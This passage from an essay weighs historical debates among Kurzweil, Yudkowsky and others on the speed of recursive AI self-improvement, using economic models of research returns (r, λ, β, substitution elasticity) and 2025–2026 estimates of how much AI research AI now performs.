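Tyler's argument preserves the old trend only if m is 1, or if some other growing input, such as the number of researchers, makes up the difference. If m is smaller, progress still accelerates, but more slowly, and the slowdown can be large. With m at 0.9, these doublings take almost a decade. This gradual acceleration contrasts with Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that self-improvement should either stop almost at once or explode, because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

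Estimates of m in the 2008 discussion differed widely. Yudkowsky's guess that computers from ten years ahead would save Intel only a month per doubling implies an m of about 0.01. The former Intel employee who disagreed with him in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* thought the relationship between computing power and progress was "close to linear", which implies an m near 1. He observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, which is what we would expect if better computers were doing the extra work. But this evidence concerns chip design, not manufacturing processes, which depend more on physical experiments.

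Tyler objected that the calculation should not have covered only Intel, because Intel's chips also help the people who write its design software, build its other equipment and put useful information on the Internet. The criticism is fair, and it means Yudkowsky's estimate was probably too low even apart from his mistake about simulations.

Yudkowsky also asked the former employee whether Moore's law would slow down now that individual processors had stopped getting much faster. The trend in processor speed broke in 2004, but in 2013 Yudkowsky reported that transistor density was still on track. So chip progress can't have depended closely on the speed of single processors, though engineers may have gained from using more processors and better software.

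Culture is a weaker part of Tyler's case because people build it up by thinking, teaching and writing, and would build it up faster if they did these things faster. If better education explains some of the past progress, that is no reason to expect sped-up researchers to progress only at the old rate.

Tyler didn't expect the pace to stay the same. In 2008 he had written that the improvement loop would run at closer to full speed once humans dropped out of it. He mainly objected to treating the intelligence explosion as something that starts in the future. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also avoids a sharp starting point, and uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. A gradual handover is compatible with large acceleration. In Moravec's mixed model, for example, machines gradually take over from people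 and growth still becomes explosive.

### The date of human-level AI and the speed afterwards

Kurzweil forecast both when machines would reach human level and how fast computing would progress after that. Yudkowsky also objected to the first forecast, but for a different reason. In 1988 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about a hundred teraflops, or 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but human-level AI did not appear.

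How much hardware AI needs depends on its software, which is much harder to predict than Moore's law. Chess shows how much software can matter. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on a computer with about a fifth of that power. That gap of about 500 points is large enough for the stronger player to win nearly every game. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could name the decade in which AI would arrive. His median estimate differed from his colleague Carl Shulman's by 45 years.

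Even so, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks good in late 2026. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on 2029, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, requires a harder test with two-hour interviews. But AI has improved a great deal since Jones and Bergen's experiment, and 2029 now seems more likely to be too late than too early.

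This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could know the decade, though with many forecasters naming many dates, someone was likely to be close. It supports Kurzweil's method less strongly, because he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, whereas today's language models learn mainly from text. They also arrived before $1,000 could buy the computing power he thought a brain required. He was right that growth in computing would matter a great deal, but the price of brain-equivalent hardware did not determine the date.

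Kurzweil's date for the Singularity depends even more on hardware. According to AI Impacts, he seems to have reached 2045 by extending the hardware trend and guessing how much machine computation it would take to transform society. Neither step involves estimating how fast AI would improve once it was doing the research.

A correct forecast for 2029 would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because he did not object to extending the trend while people still do much of the research, as they will until AI can do most of it. In 2008 he said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015. The date when such AI arrives would not settle the matter either, because a slow takeoff could begin in 2027 and a fast one in 2050. The relevant evidence is how the pace of progress changes as machines take over more of the research.

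## What have later models found about the returns on AI doing AI research?

Yudkowsky proposed a research programme instead of trend lines. Each side would write its position as growth curves showing how much further improvement a given amount of thinking produces, and would say which curves it believes history rules out. Researchers would then combine the positions in one model and derive a probability distribution over outcomes. No such model existed in 2013, but economists now have a partial one, whose predictions depend mostly on a single ratio.

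### From k to r

Yudkowsky sorted the positions by k, the multiplication factor from his comparison with a nuclear pile. Someone who expects a "fizzle", with k below one, can argue that most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain. If so, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back about log w. Reinvesting the gain gives log(w + log w), which is only slightly more, and the sequence soon stops rising. A k just above one gives "combustion", a view he attributes to Hanson. In that view, any one AI is tiny beside an economy of seven billion people, so growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work.

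An "explosion" needs quick reinvestment as well as a high k. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The economists' model comes from the study of ordinary innovation. Let S be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let R be the research input. In suitable units,

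growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and it is below one if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the proportional growth that the same research input produces. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

This r plays roughly the same role for doublings as k does for neutrons. If research input permanently doubles, S ends up r doublings higher than it otherwise would. Once machines do the research and R rises in proportion to S, those r doublings of technology also produce r doublings of research, which lead to r² more doublings of technology, and so on. Each addition is smaller than the last if r is below one and larger if r is above one.

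To estimate r, we need to know how fast both the technology and the research input have grown. Steady growth requires the rise in R^λ to offset the fall in S^(−β) exactly, so r equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. Suppose that two technologies have both been growing at 20 percent a year when machines take over the research:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S before the handover | 20% a year | 20% a year |
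| Growth of R before the handover | 10% a year | 40% a year |
| λ and β | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 2 |
| r | 2 | 0.5 |
| Length of each doubling afterwards, compared with the last | 0.71 | 2 |
| S ten years after the handover | infinite | 3 times its starting level |

On the old trend, S would have reached 7.4 times its starting level after ten years. Technology A far exceeds that and technology B falls well short, although their charts were identical until the handover. We therefore can't predict from a chart of output alone, like Kurzweil's, whether progress will rise above the trend or fall below it, and the Lucas critique doesn't settle this either. Looking at output and research input together does help, provided λ and β stay the same when machines replace people.

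In Kurzweil's basic loop, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which makes λ and β both 1 and r exactly 1. This is the borderline case, in which the doubling time never changes. Yudkowsky's 36-month sum assumes that constant effort produced Moore's law, which makes β zero and r infinite.

### Estimates of r

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), stresses that research productivity is falling, so the same rate of progress takes ever more research. That is good evidence that β is above zero. But productivity falls for both technologies in the table, by about 10 percent a year for A and 40 percent for B, and A still explodes. Whether a technology explodes depends on whether it grows faster than the research input.

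In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over those four decades, research input doubled about four times while density doubled about twenty times, which puts r near 5. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research input by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower.

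Chip designers also have to wait for factories, whereas AI developers can use better software almost at once, so most recent research is about whether software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of computers. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, when AI does all the research, software efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if and only if r is above one.

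In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from those estimates that r may be above one, though the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the same test to AI software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both studies to imply that a fixed human workforce would not produce accelerating progress, so any acceleration must come from AI's own contribution to research.

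The most useful estimates of r come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers three areas of AI research and uses the number of people who had published papers in each area as the research input. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one excludes values below one.

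Chan and colleagues average the central estimates over the three areas and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speedup would still take only about 23 months.

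The larger doubts are about r itself. Computing power grew quickly over the same years and may have produced some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Nobody knows how well a count of authors measures research input.

Even an r below one would allow a large one-off surge. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than it does today, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. If research input rose ten-thousandfold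 and r were 0.5, software efficiency would eventually be a hundred times higher than otherwise, even without further feedback. This assumes that all these researchers would have enough computing power to test their ideas.

### Computing power for experiments

Whether they could depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase computing power per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If σ is above one, thinking can largely make up for missing experiments, and an explosion still requires only that r be above one. If σ is below one, the stock of computers limits research input, and an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that each advance makes the next easier. With a negative β, human researchers could set off an explosion without help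 from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model. The first version counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. The second version counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

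The data can't show which version is right. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

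An intermediate value would still allow a sizeable speedup. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and computing start with equal weight, the pace of research relative to today's is

(½K^(−0.4) + ½L^(−0.4))^(−2.5)

where K is computing power and L is labour, both set at 1 today. As L grows without limit, its term vanishes and the pace approaches (½)^(−2.5), or about 6. That would rule out an explosion, but AI software would still make a year's progress in two months.

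### Algorithms and hardware

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and the evidence so far supports him. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Algorithms have improved at least threefold a year, meaning that the same performance takes a third as much computing, and one recent estimate is sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms have contributed roughly three to four times as much as better chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities.

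Kurzweil's chart omits this growth because it records only the cost of hardware. But algorithms and hardware have not advanced independently. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the initial stage of training has been faster for large models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. Some of the new algorithms help only on bigger computers. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power for training. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. Kaplan, too, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

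More capable AI can also raise revenue, which buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a fuller version of their model, but Kurzweil left it out of his equations.

### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round its "generation time", the same quantity that made Fermi's pile slow. If a round can never take less than three months, at most four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to infinite improvement. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

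Ord thinks it very likely that there is some minimum round length. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate from its human-driven rate to a much faster exponential rate, stay there once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off near some limit. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can now take three months or more, though developers can improve a trained model without starting again. A minimum round length supports Kurzweil's doubts about growth that reaches infinity, but it gives no reason to expect his old doubling times. Ord's example of a dangerous outcome is just a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of human progress into each year.

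He also warns against drawing firm conclusions from an estimate of r based on a few years of data. Returns can rise or fall as the technology improves, so knowing whether r was above or below one in those years isn't enough to tell whether an explosion will follow.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI already does a good part of the work of AI research. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues add later Anthropic data showing that AI completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. AI also helps choose what to do next. In Favaro and Clark's comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human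 researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while the company's 2025 models did so 50 percent of the time.

To see whether this loop could sustain an acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Each one-point gain requires algorithms about 15 percent better. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, so they estimate r at roughly 1. At that value, each point also requires about 15 percent more research. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

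Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even with the fourfold figure, the loop returned a little over half of what it needed.

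That result depends on uncertain estimates. One estimate in their survey of the evidence is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. This would put r at about 2 and lower the requirement to about 7 percent a point, which the loop would already have met if the fourfold figure were right. Research input may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the value of each point is rising, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, an average since early 2025 understates that value for the latest models.

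Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improvement should either stall or break through, with little in between. For more than a year, though, AI research has been in between, with machines doing a growing share of the work and people still directing it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected something like this. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that slightly worse AI will speed up research before any AI can transform it, so the pace should rise gradually. The takeoff he describes is still fast by historical standards. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

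The evidence from 2026 favours Christiano's view that automation begins gradually, but research can still speed up suddenly as the last tasks are automated. If machines do their share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research runs twice as fast when machines do half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few tasks, and Chan and colleagues report that there are no data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow the rest.
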